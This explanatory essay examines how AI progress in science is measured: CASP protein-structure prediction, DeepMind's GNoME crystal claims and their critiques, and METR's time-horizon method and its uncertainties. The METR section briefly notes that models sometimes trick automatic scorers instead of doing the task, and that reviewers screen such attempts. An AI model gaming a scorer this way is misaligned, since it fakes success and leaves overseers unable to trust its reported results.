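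CASP17, in 2026, focused on these weaknesses. The organisers told laboratories that a protein AlphaFold 3 could model well was probably not worth sending. They added a separate category for immune complexes and asked for more RNA, large assemblies and proteins with few known relatives. A count CASP published during the season lists 35 RNA targets and 31 proteins and protein complexes.

A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places at the conference in Rome in November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, lists wins for single proteins, for immune complexes and for complexes overall. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and picks the most promising structure. The report gives ranks but no scores, and a team can come first while getting many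 targets wrong, as kozakovvajda did on antibodies in 2024. The wins therefore do not show that anyone has got past the plateau of CASP16.

### Why blind prediction makes a good test

A language model may have read the answer to an ordinary exam question during training. In CASP, a laboratory has measured each target's structure or is about to, but entrants cannot look it up. Prior exposure to the answers is harder to rule out in tests that rely on publication dates. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026), researchers tested language models on structures that the Protein Data Bank released from August 2026 onwards. They assumed that these structures were too recent to be in the training data, but acknowledged that the dates do not prove it.

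Even a new protein structure is often easy to predict because it resembles an old one. *Calpha* (2026), a language model with added protein training, was tested on 200 structures released in early 2025. For comparison, copying the most similar structure in the training data scored 0.844 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.5 usually means the same fold. Keeping the new structures secret would not by itself have prevented copying from scoring well. A good test also has to include proteins without close relatives, or report them separately, as Miao (2026) recommends in a talk on RNA-Puzzles, a similar blind test for RNA.

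GDT_TS and DockQ scores are also hard to dispute, because anyone with the predicted and experimental coordinates can calculate them, and a well-written explanation earns no points. Written answers are harder to grade. The researchers who tested language models on recent proteins had to replace a grading scheme that counted confident descriptions of the wrong kind of protein as refusals to answer.

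Determining a protein's structure by experiment takes a lot of work, which also protects the test. An entrant cannot check a guess without running the experiment, so they have little room to submit one attempt after another until something works. But the work involved also keeps the test small. CASP16 needed 56 laboratories to supply about a hundred targets, and after the assessors divided these into categories, some of the most interesting conclusions rested on a handful of proteins.

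### Whose time the score represents

If determining a structure by experiment takes a laboratory a year, the 101 targets of CASP16 represent about a century of human work. The entrants do none of this experimental work, and it would take just as long if they had guessed at random.

No person can work out a protein's structure just by thinking about its sequence, so there is no direct human baseline for the prediction. The closest is the two weeks that expert teams have for each target, but they use AlphaFold or similar software for most of the work, so this isn't the time a person would need without AI.

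The experts' contribution has also become hard to detect. For much of CASP's history, teams with human input beat the automatic servers, but in CASP16 a server scored highest on single proteins. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* compares AlphaFold 3's automatic submissions with those of a group that also adjusted its predictions by hand, and finds no significant gain from the extra effort.

CASP entrants do not choose what to study. Laboratories offer proteins and the organisers select from them, which leaves out any protein whose structure nobody has been able to determine. Much of the difficulty of research is in finding a question that is worth a year's work and can be answered in that time, and others have done this before CASP entrants begin.

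The organisers' choice of proteins also affects the trend in scores. A lower average at CASP17 than at CASP16 would not be evidence that the programs had become worse, because the organisers deliberately sought proteins that the programs predict badly. Some of the gain on complexes between 2022 and 2024 may also have come from easier targets. Running the same program in every round, as the organisers do with versions of AlphaFold, helps to separate changes in the programs from changes in the difficulty of the targets. Forecasters can still learn little from the scores for single proteins after 2020, since these are close to the highest that the experiments allow.

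Above all, a program can win CASP without being able to do anything except predict protein structures. AlphaFold 2 could not read a paper, write code or plan an experiment. Its win in 2020 was a major scientific result, but it gave little reason to expect that AI would soon do a biologist's other work.

### General agents on CASP16 targets

Giving the same proteins to a general system can help show how far this skill is separate from general ability. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are language models that can write and run programs on their own. Each agent had a fixed amount of time to predict the position of every atom in CASP16 targets from their sequences, and none could use other neural networks such as AlphaFold.

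The agents could search databases of known sequences and structures in the open-book setting but not in the closed-book setting. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 did best, with an average GDT_TS of 56.9 open-book and 24.1 closed-book.

The closed-book score is barely above the rule-of-thumb figure for a random structure. This suggests that the agents had not memorised the answers, which they could have done because CASP16 ended two years before the test. With databases, the agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins that had a close relative of known structure, but they averaged less than half its score where a search found no relative. Most of their success therefore came from finding and adapting existing structures, which biologists had been doing for decades before AlphaFold.

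Agents also need a way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Zheng and colleagues tested whether feedback from Rosetta, an established protein-modelling program, or from a traditional calculation of the forces between atoms could identify the better of two attempts an agent had made in the same session, and both were barely better than guessing. AlphaFold's confidence scores give it a large advantage in choosing between attempts. In CASP16, one team supplied about 8,000 AlphaFold models for each of many targets, and the model chosen by confidence score was typically almost as good as the best one.

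Zheng and colleagues conclude that "we have totally underestimated the power of coding agents" on protein folding. That seems too strong for a system that scores 24 without a database, although it is impressive that a general-purpose model can build a working prediction method within a time limit. The task is also artificial because it bans other neural networks. An agent in a real laboratory could download AlphaFold 3, run it, and do about as well. The comparison does support the view that CASP measures a narrow skill, since agents that can do many other kinds of work score far below a program that can only predict structures.

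Training a language model directly on protein structures brings it closer to specialised programs, but it still scores lower. On 34 targets from CASP14, *RumiFold* (2026) reports a GDT_TS of 45 out of 100 for such a model and 52 for SimpleFold, a specialised program. Both worked from a single sequence, without the related sequences that AlphaFold 2 used in 2020.

### Predicting experiments in other sciences

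Other fields have prediction tasks that people can attempt too. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2025) showed human experts and general language models two versions of a neuroscience paper's summary, one genuine and one with an altered result. The 171 experts picked the genuine version 63% of the time on average and the models 81%, where guessing would give 50%. The models were early and weak by 2026 standards.

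The human time here depends on how the task is defined. An expert can choose between two summaries in minutes, so a model that picks the right one has done minutes of human work, even though the experiment behind the summaries may have taken years. It would be reasonable to credit the model with some of those years only if its predictions were reliable enough for a laboratory to skip the experiment, and 81% on a choice between two prepared answers is well short of that. The model also doesn't have to propose a result itself, because someone else has written both options.

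A test on AI research is closer to a decision that scientists face. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) tested how well people and language models could predict which of two competing ideas from published papers had performed better in experiments. On questions about language processing, 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that was trained on thousands of similar pairs and could search for papers was right 64.4% of the time. It reached 77% on the full set of questions, while OpenAI's o3, a stronger general model without the special training, did no better than chance. As with proteins, training on one kind of question mattered more than general ability, though o3 dates from early 2025 and newer models may need less of that training.

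## Predicted crystals and the claim of 800 years of knowledge

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) had predicted 2.2 million new crystals. The predictions had not gone through a blind test like CASP. Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, called the result "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". GNoME searches for inorganic crystals, the regular arrangements of atoms that make up salts, ceramics, alloys and semiconductors. A new crystal might improve a battery or a solar cell if someone can make it and it does not break down into something else.

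### What "stable" means

Merchant and Cubuk describe about 380,000 of the crystals as the most stable. A crystal counts as stable if no other substance or mixture with the same atoms in the same proportions has a lower energy. The lowest energies available across all proportions form a boundary called the convex hull. A crystal's energy above the hull is the energy it would release by breaking down.

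Suppose that elements A and B have one known compound, AB, with an energy 0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom below that of the separate elements, and that GNoME's candidate is A₃B. The same atoms could instead form a mixture of AB and pure A, with half the atoms in each, and the mixture's energy would average 0.20 eV per atom below that of the elements. If A₃B is 0.25 eV per atom below the elements, it is more stable than the mixture and lies on the hull. If it is only 0.15 eV below, it lies 0.05 eV above the hull and will tend to break down.

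A new crystal can also push another new crystal off the hull. Suppose GNoME also proposes A₂B, at 0.28 eV below the elements. That is lower in energy than a mixture of AB and A, at 0.27 eV below, but higher than a mixture of A₃B and AB, at 0.30 eV below. A₂B therefore drops off the hull once A₃B is on it. Both would count towards the 2.2 million crystals that fall below the hull of earlier databases, but only A₃B would be among the 381,000 that *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports as being on the final hull. Later discoveries will remove some of these, just as GNoME's discoveries removed at least 5,000 crystals that older databases listed as stable.

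### How GNoME filters its candidates

GNoME generated more than a billion candidates by replacing some or all of the atoms of one element in known crystals with atoms of another. A neural network then estimated each candidate's energy from its atoms and their neighbours, and the system discarded those that looked too unstable. In a second method, the network assessed chemical formulas alone, and the system tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising formula.

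The researchers then checked the candidates that the network selected using density functional theory (DFT), a standard but much slower way of approximating a crystal's energy from quantum mechanics. They added the results to the training data and repeated the process six times. At first, fewer than 6% of the selected structures were stable according to DFT. By the end, over 80% were, or 33% when the network was given only a chemical formula.

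The 80% measures agreement between two calculations. Merchant and colleagues also repeated some of the calculations with a more accurate form of DFT, and 84% of the two- and three-element crystals they had found remained stable. This is reassuring about the calculations, but it doesn't test the predictions experimentally.

### Recalculating the 800 years

Merchant and Cubuk do not explain how they got 800 years, but other numbers in their announcement give about the same figure. They credit earlier computational searches with 28,000 new materials over the previous decade, or 2,800 a year.

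$$\frac{2.2\ \text{million}}{2{,}800\ \text{per year}}\approx 786\ \text{years}$$

If this is the calculation, the figure doesn't measure human working time. It compares how quickly one computer search predicted crystals with how quickly earlier ones did, in calendar years for the whole field. Berkeley Lab (2023), which leads one of the earlier efforts, the Materials Project, notes that GNoME's developers trained it on data and methods from a decade of that project's work. The earlier work used for comparison therefore helped produce GNoME's predictions.

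The two counts also measure different things. The 28,000 is the increase in the number of crystals on the hull, from 20,000 to 48,000. The corresponding number for GNoME is 381,000, which gives 136 years rather than 800.

Other past rates are just as defensible. Merchant and colleagues report that stable crystals from other sources rose from 35,000 to 48,000 between 2021 and 2023, or roughly 6,000 a year. Experiments account for about 20,000 of the stable crystals, an average of some 200 a year over the century or so since X-ray crystallography began.

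| Crystals counted | At 200 a year (experiments) | At 2,800 a year (computation, previous decade) | At 6,000 a year (computation, 2021–2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million, below the old hull | 11,000 years | 786 years | 367 years |
| 381,000, on the final hull | 1,900 years | 136 years | 64 years |
| 736, made in laboratories | 3.7 years | 3 months | 6 weeks |

The last row counts crystals that other laboratories had made independently by the time of the announcement. DeepMind could have claimed a more flattering 11,000 years by using the experimental rate. But the choice of inputs determines the answer, which ranges from six weeks to 11,000 years.

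### What the 736 matches show

GNoME started from 2021 copies of databases, and laboratories went on making crystals while it ran, so the matches are a real check on its predictions. A second check used 3,182 compositions that the Materials Project had added after the 2021 copy. GNoME's database contained 2,202 of them, or 69%, and had the right structure for 91% of those.

Both results suggest that a crystal somebody makes is quite likely to be on GNoME's list. They do not show how likely a crystal on the list is to be real, because a list of every conceivable crystal would match every experiment. Nobody has a record of GNoME's failures like the one CASP keeps for its entrants, and the 736 crystals are only 0.2% of the 381,000. Human chemists made all 736 without GNoME's help, so they are evidence of accuracy but not of work saved.

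### Cheetham and Seshadri's objections

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Cheetham and Seshadri, materials chemists from the University of California, Santa Barbara, asked whether the crystals were credible, novel and useful. They looked through 250 entries in an online selection of GNoME's results and ten random entries from the full list of 384,870.

Some entries were hard to believe. TbSmF₃₀, for example, has two metal atoms and thirty fluorine atoms, and contains whole molecules of fluorine gas. In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, cited H₂O₁₁, which most high-school students could see was wrong.

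A more widespread problem is that GNoME puts every atom in a fixed place. In TbSmSeO₂, terbium and samarium occupy separate positions, although they have the same charge and nearly the same size. In a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random, giving a variant of a known compound. The calculations don't capture this because they describe crystals at absolute zero, whereas the heat of a furnace favours disorder.

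Artificial ordering affects far more than a few examples. It makes crystals less symmetrical, and the four most common symmetry types on GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry. Together they cover about a third of the entries. Among the 24 most common types in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main archive of crystals from experiments, only one lacks a centre of symmetry, and it covers 1% of structures. Merchant and colleagues counted 45,500 new structural patterns, compared with 8,000 in the Materials Project, but some of their patterns are probably just new ways of ordering atoms that would not stay ordered.

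Cheetham and Seshadri found a known relative in the ICSD for each of the ten random entries. They considered the compositions generally credible and were impressed by one, a new composition in a complicated family of alloys. They had "yet to find any strikingly novel compounds" but expected the list to contain some.

About 11% of the entries are highly radioactive compounds, which limits their usefulness. More than 18,000 contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are available only in minute amounts. A ton of uranium, for example, yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,500 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Cheetham and Seshadri would not call any entry a material until somebody had shown that it could do something useful.

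Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in its paper. It pointed to the hundreds of crystals that other laboratories had made, and said it had deliberately put different elements into known structures. It also called the list "candidate materials", which is close to Cheetham and Seshadri's description of it as a list of proposed compounds. Merchant and colleagues had acknowledged in 2023 that disorder and whether anyone could make the crystals were open problems.

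DeepMind has a point about novelty, since a familiar structure with different elements can have very different properties. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 of GNoME's public entries with formulas experimenters had reported since 1980. About 77% had a familiar ratio of atoms, such as one to one to three, but fewer than 4% used a combination of elements found in the experimental record.

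But new combinations are easy to produce when a formula has many elements. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) finds that 87% of GNoME's released crystals contain four or five elements, compared with 29% in a broad collection of databases. It also finds that at least 97.9% of the crystals in each computer-generated set it examined were missing from the Materials Project, even when the crystals came from simple enumeration. Absence from that database is therefore weak evidence of a discovery.

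### A-Lab and its 41 compounds

DeepMind's announcement also promoted A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, as a way to turn predictions into real materials. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a rate of about 880 a year. The targets came from the Materials Project, and the team cross-checked them against DeepMind's data.

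Machine-learning models trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured how the product scattered X-rays. Software then compared the pattern with the one expected for the target material. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program proposed a new recipe.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the patterns and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They looked most closely at 36 compounds that the laboratory classed as full successes. For 24, they found no evidence that the atoms had the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known. For 18, the measured pattern matched the expected one very poorly. Three were already in the ICSD. Some compounds had more than one problem.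 Five belonged to the same family as Naples Yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

X-rays cannot always distinguish a new compound from a known one. They scatter from electrons, and tin and antimony atoms have almost the same number of them, so swapping the two elements barely changes the pattern. A program that checks only whether the data fit its target compound may therefore report success when a known compound would fit equally well.

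Gerbrand Ceder, who led the work, conceded in VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Szymanski and colleagues later explained in an *Author Correction* that they had meant the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one target that had mistakenly been in the training data, re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes, while the results for the other four were inconclusive.

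By the corrected count, the robots made 36 of 57 targets, counting partly disordered versions as successes. That is still a notable achievement in automation. Leeman and colleagues' count of zero instead measures how much the robots added to chemistry.

### Proposed and verified crystals

There is little evidence that GNoME's list has led laboratories to new materials. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) identified seventeen GNoME structures that experimenters had recently made, but did not show that the list had guided their work. A blog by the agency Winsome Marketing repeats DeepMind's claim that GNoME structures guided chemists to several previously unknown caesium compounds. If the claim is true, these compounds are a better example of GNoME's contribution than the 736, though they are few.

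Researchers have mostly used the data for more computation. *Energy-GNoME* (2024) narrows the list to candidate battery cathodes, solar-cell materials and materials that turn heat into electricity. Merchant and colleagues also used GNoME's energy calculations to train models that simulate how atoms move. These models may be more useful than the list, and they don't depend on anyone making the crystals.

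The best recent evidence on how often such predictions come true concerns other databases. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 three-element compounds that three public databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and heated some of the samples for another week. Eight formed the predicted structure or another ordered one, but three of these were already known. Only three were ordered compounds at compositions nobody had reported.

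If 3 in 34 of GNoME's 381,000 crystals were equally new and real, the list would contain about 34,000 discoveries, more than all the stable crystals found in a century of experiments. That is a good reason to take the list seriously even if most entries are wrong. But the estimate is very uncertain, because with only 34 attempts the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 24%, and another method might have made some of the compounds that failed. GNoME's rate could also be lower, because its crystals generally have more elements. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), which used a model to estimate how easily chemists could make each compound, suggests that GNoME's search for variety has produced candidates that are less practical.

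Better selection of targets would help. Eleven of the 34 targets were below the hull in one of the databases, had a low predicted risk of disorder and passed a calculation that tests whether a crystal's vibrations would pull it apart. All eight targets that formed were among these eleven. Di Gianluca and colleagues found this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new compounds. They also describe an earlier team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds by staying within one well-understood chemical family.

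A bulk equivalent for GNoME should therefore count only the crystals that somebody has verified, or multiply the whole list by a measured success rate. Nobody has measured that rate, but testing a few hundred random entries would give a fair estimate. Testing all 381,000 would take one laboratory about 310 years at A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, and chemists would still have to check the X-ray patterns.

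## Time horizons: the length of software task a model can finish

Computer code is much easier to check than a predicted crystal. A program can test whether an AI's code works, and researchers can time people doing the same job. METR uses both measurements to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian credit METR's chart of these estimates with helping to build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

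### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, and the version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 in about 80 families of similar tasks. Of the 228 tasks, 66 are very short, 157 are mostly longer jobs in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and five are optimisation problems from machine-learning research. A task of a few minutes might be looking up a fact online, and a longer one might be training a program to sort data into categories. Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer that checks whether an attempt succeeded.

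METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, and these timed attempts are the human baselines. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. If a fourth person gives up after six hours, the length is still two hours, because METR leaves out failed attempts. Where METR has no usable baseline, a researcher or another expert estimates the length.

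Next, the model attempts each task six to eight times without human help. It works as an agent, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR looks for attempts in which the model tricked the scorer instead of doing the task, and human reviewers decide whether to change the scores for those attempts. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. If $t$ is a task's length, the model's chance of success is

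$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

This is a logistic curve, which looks like a falling S when plotted against the logarithm of $t$. The number $h$ is the 50% horizon, because $p$ is one half when $t$ equals $h$. The number $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most probable. Each task in a large family gets less weight in the fit, so that nine similar tasks count as three.

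Turning the formula round gives the horizon for any success rate $p$:

$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model has an $h$ of 4 hours and a $\beta$ of 1. Its chance of success is 94% on a 15-minute task, 50% on a 4-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 4 × (1/0.8 − 1), or one hour. If $\beta$ were 0.6, the 50% horizon would still be 4 hours, but the 80% horizon would drop to 24 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 has roughly this slope, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

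### Results from 2025 and 2026

Kwa and colleagues published the first results in March 2025, using 170 tasks. The horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, slightly more than tripling each year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, had a horizon of just under an hour.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, repeated the measurements for 14 models with the new suite. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, in many cases because the instructions were confusing or the scorer was faulty. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table compares some of the results in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

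| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The models had hardly changed between the two measurements, so the choice of tasks alone can change the doubling time by 34 days.

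This suite also soon became too easy to measure models well. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, which is wide because the model failed so few of the tasks. METR added the last model on the chart, Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026.

METR published results for a harder set of tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. An increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours twenty months later is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. This roughly fits the reported rate, although the two horizons were measured on different tasks.

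There is good evidence that horizons have grown faster since 2023 than before, but it is less clear that progress sped up further during 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. With the January suite, METR had already found doubling times on either side of that, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

The new result also makes Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026 look close after all, if horizons on the new and old tasks are comparable.

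### Tasks that need judgement

These horizons come from tasks where a program can check the answer. METR's November update also tested models on work that people have to judge, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, but the scores had improved. METR describes newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can pass the bar without being one that METR's staff would want to use.

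On another task, scoring philosophical arguments, the models performed worse than humans. Philosophy has no answer key, so this result depends on whose judgement is used as the standard.

METR cannot easily turn such results into time horizons. Its method requires many tasks of different lengths, each with a clear pass or fail, and an expert has to grade every answer that a program cannot score. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

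Models may be weaker at these tasks because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and receives a reward for success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check millions of attempts. It is much harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, because success is hard to define and may take a long time to confirm. Kinniment and colleagues find that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and are also improving on work that is hard to score. But anyone who uses the 27-hour horizon to forecast when AI will automate research has to assume that models' judgement will improve quickly enough not to slow the rest of the research.

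### Common misreadings

Transformer complains that people share screenshots of METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR's measurements do not support such a broad conclusion.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 12 hours, not to how long the model works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go and need to look up less. METR does not report how long agents take, because this depends heavily on which company runs the model and how.

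A model with a 12-hour horizon can save someone much less than 12 hours, or even slow them down. Suppose a newcomer to a project needs 12 hours for a task, the model has a 50% chance of completing it, and reviewing the model's attempt takes two hours. By the formula in section 1, the newcomer spends an average of 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 8 hours with the model and saves four. Someone who knows the project might need only two hours for the same task. With the model, that person would spend an average of 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 hours and lose one.

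Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR has found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though with horizons of different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some areas, human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian mention an earlier METR study of questions about videos, in which human time had little relation to whether an AI succeeded, and a study by Mertens and colleagues, which found human time to be a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

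Even in software, work that passes an automatic test may not be good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified is a popular test in which AI agents make changes to real software projects. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that the people who maintain those projects would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people assess the whole result instead of using an automatic scorer. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite.

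### How uncertain the numbers are

The shortage of long tasks causes much of the uncertainty. Alexander Barry examined this problem in a March 2026 note for METR, which had by then corrected a statistical mistake that inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. Of the 228 tasks, 34 are public. Leaving those out lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from five machine-learning research problems among the public tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, so the high scores may be genuine. Even so, the estimate is not very precise, because it depends so much on those five problems.

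A model's estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to its results. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures had raised the horizon because a steep logistic curve gives almost no chance of failing a very short task. When a model fails a few of them, the best fit is a shallower curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used the same slope for every model. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours.

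The human times are uncertain as well. Nguyen and Fithian report that the times for 29% of all the tasks, and for 26 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, were estimated by experts rather than measured. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four.

Errors of this size make the longest tasks look longer than they are. A 10-hour task has a good chance of ranking among the longest if someone estimates it at 25 hours, but not if they estimate it at 4. People have therefore overestimated a disproportionate share of the tasks ranked longest, and models that complete them get too much credit. Barry's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, to between 7 and 9 hours, but the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

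Counting failed human attempts, by contrast, raises the estimate. If only the fastest of four people finishes a task, METR uses that person's time, although most people would need longer or never finish. For a model like Opus 4.6, the increase ErnestScribbler found could roughly cancel out Barry's correction. ErnestScribbler also found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the confidence intervals by only 14%.

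Doubling times are much less sensitive to such errors. If the people METR timed all took twice as long as typical professionals, every task length would be twice what it should be, and so would every model's horizon, but horizons would still double in the same number of months.

An error that grows with task length would change the trend, and ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. Suppose that measured horizons rise from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, the slower group would have needed 16 hours for the longer tasks. The true increase would then be four doublings, or one every three months. The public data are not enough to check this, so ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed.

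Barry replies to many of these worries that most reasonable changes leave a horizon inside METR's published confidence interval, which is true partly because the intervals are so wide. In practice, Opus 4.6's "12 hours" means anything from a long morning to more than a working week. The growth over several years is much better established because it is so large. Horizons rose by a factor of about 200 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, and a correction by a factor of two or three could not account for that.

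### Why success falls as tasks get longer

The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length without explaining it. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation in 2025. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every stretch of a task that would take a person one minute. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. The agent's chance of getting through a task of length $t$ is then

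$$p(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is again the 50% horizon. Success has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. The chained invoices in section 1 worked in the same way, with a 5% risk in each six-minute step.

Ord's model predicts that the horizon at an 80% success rate will be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon will be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that means 3 hours 52 minutes at 80% and about 10 minutes at 99%.

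METR's estimates do not fit a constant hazard very well. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 70 minutes, less than a third of what it predicts. The difference is smaller in Barry's altered data, where the model succeeds at every task under 15 minutes. There the 50% horizon is 9 hours and the 80% horizon is a little over 2 hours, compared with a prediction of 2 hours 54 minutes. Part of the misfit therefore comes from failures on very easy tasks, and those failures may have little to do with task length.

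A more flexible version of the model lets the risk change as a task goes on. Gus Hamilton fitted a curve of this type, called a Weibull curve, to METR's data:

$$p(t)=2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When $k$ is 1, this is Ord's model. When $k$ is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Barry fitted the same kind of curve to the results for Opus 4.6 and, after correcting for errors in the human times, found a 50% horizon of 6 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 14 minutes. These horizons imply a $k$ of about 0.66, so the risk per minute falls by about a fifth each time the length doubles.

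One explanation is that an agent that gets through the early part of a job has understood it and is less likely to go wrong later. The same pattern would also appear if some tasks suit the agent better than others. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half 100 hours. Average success would be 75% on one-hour tasks, 52% on four-hour tasks and 47% on eight-hour tasks. The hourly risk of failure would seem to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task.

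Repeated attempts give some evidence for this second explanation. If failure were mostly bad luck, an agent that attempted the same task several times would often get mixed results. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that, if attempts were independent and METR's curve were right, agents would succeed every time or fail every time in about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts, but in the data they do so in 83%. Success therefore depends heavily on the particular task, and task length explains only some of the difference between tasks.

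These models also give very different estimates at high reliability, which matters most to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. For Opus 4.6, assuming a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while extending METR's logistic curve gives about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

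### Human time, difficulty and BRIDGE

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian find that this holds well over METR's suite as a whole, but that difficulty hardly rises among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes.

This matters most for models from GPT-4's generation, whose horizons lie between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for some of them fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Their version also predicts results on unseen tasks better than METR's, and most of the improvement comes from these models. An increase in the horizon from 4 minutes to 15, almost two doublings on METR's chart, probably reflects only a small gain in ability.

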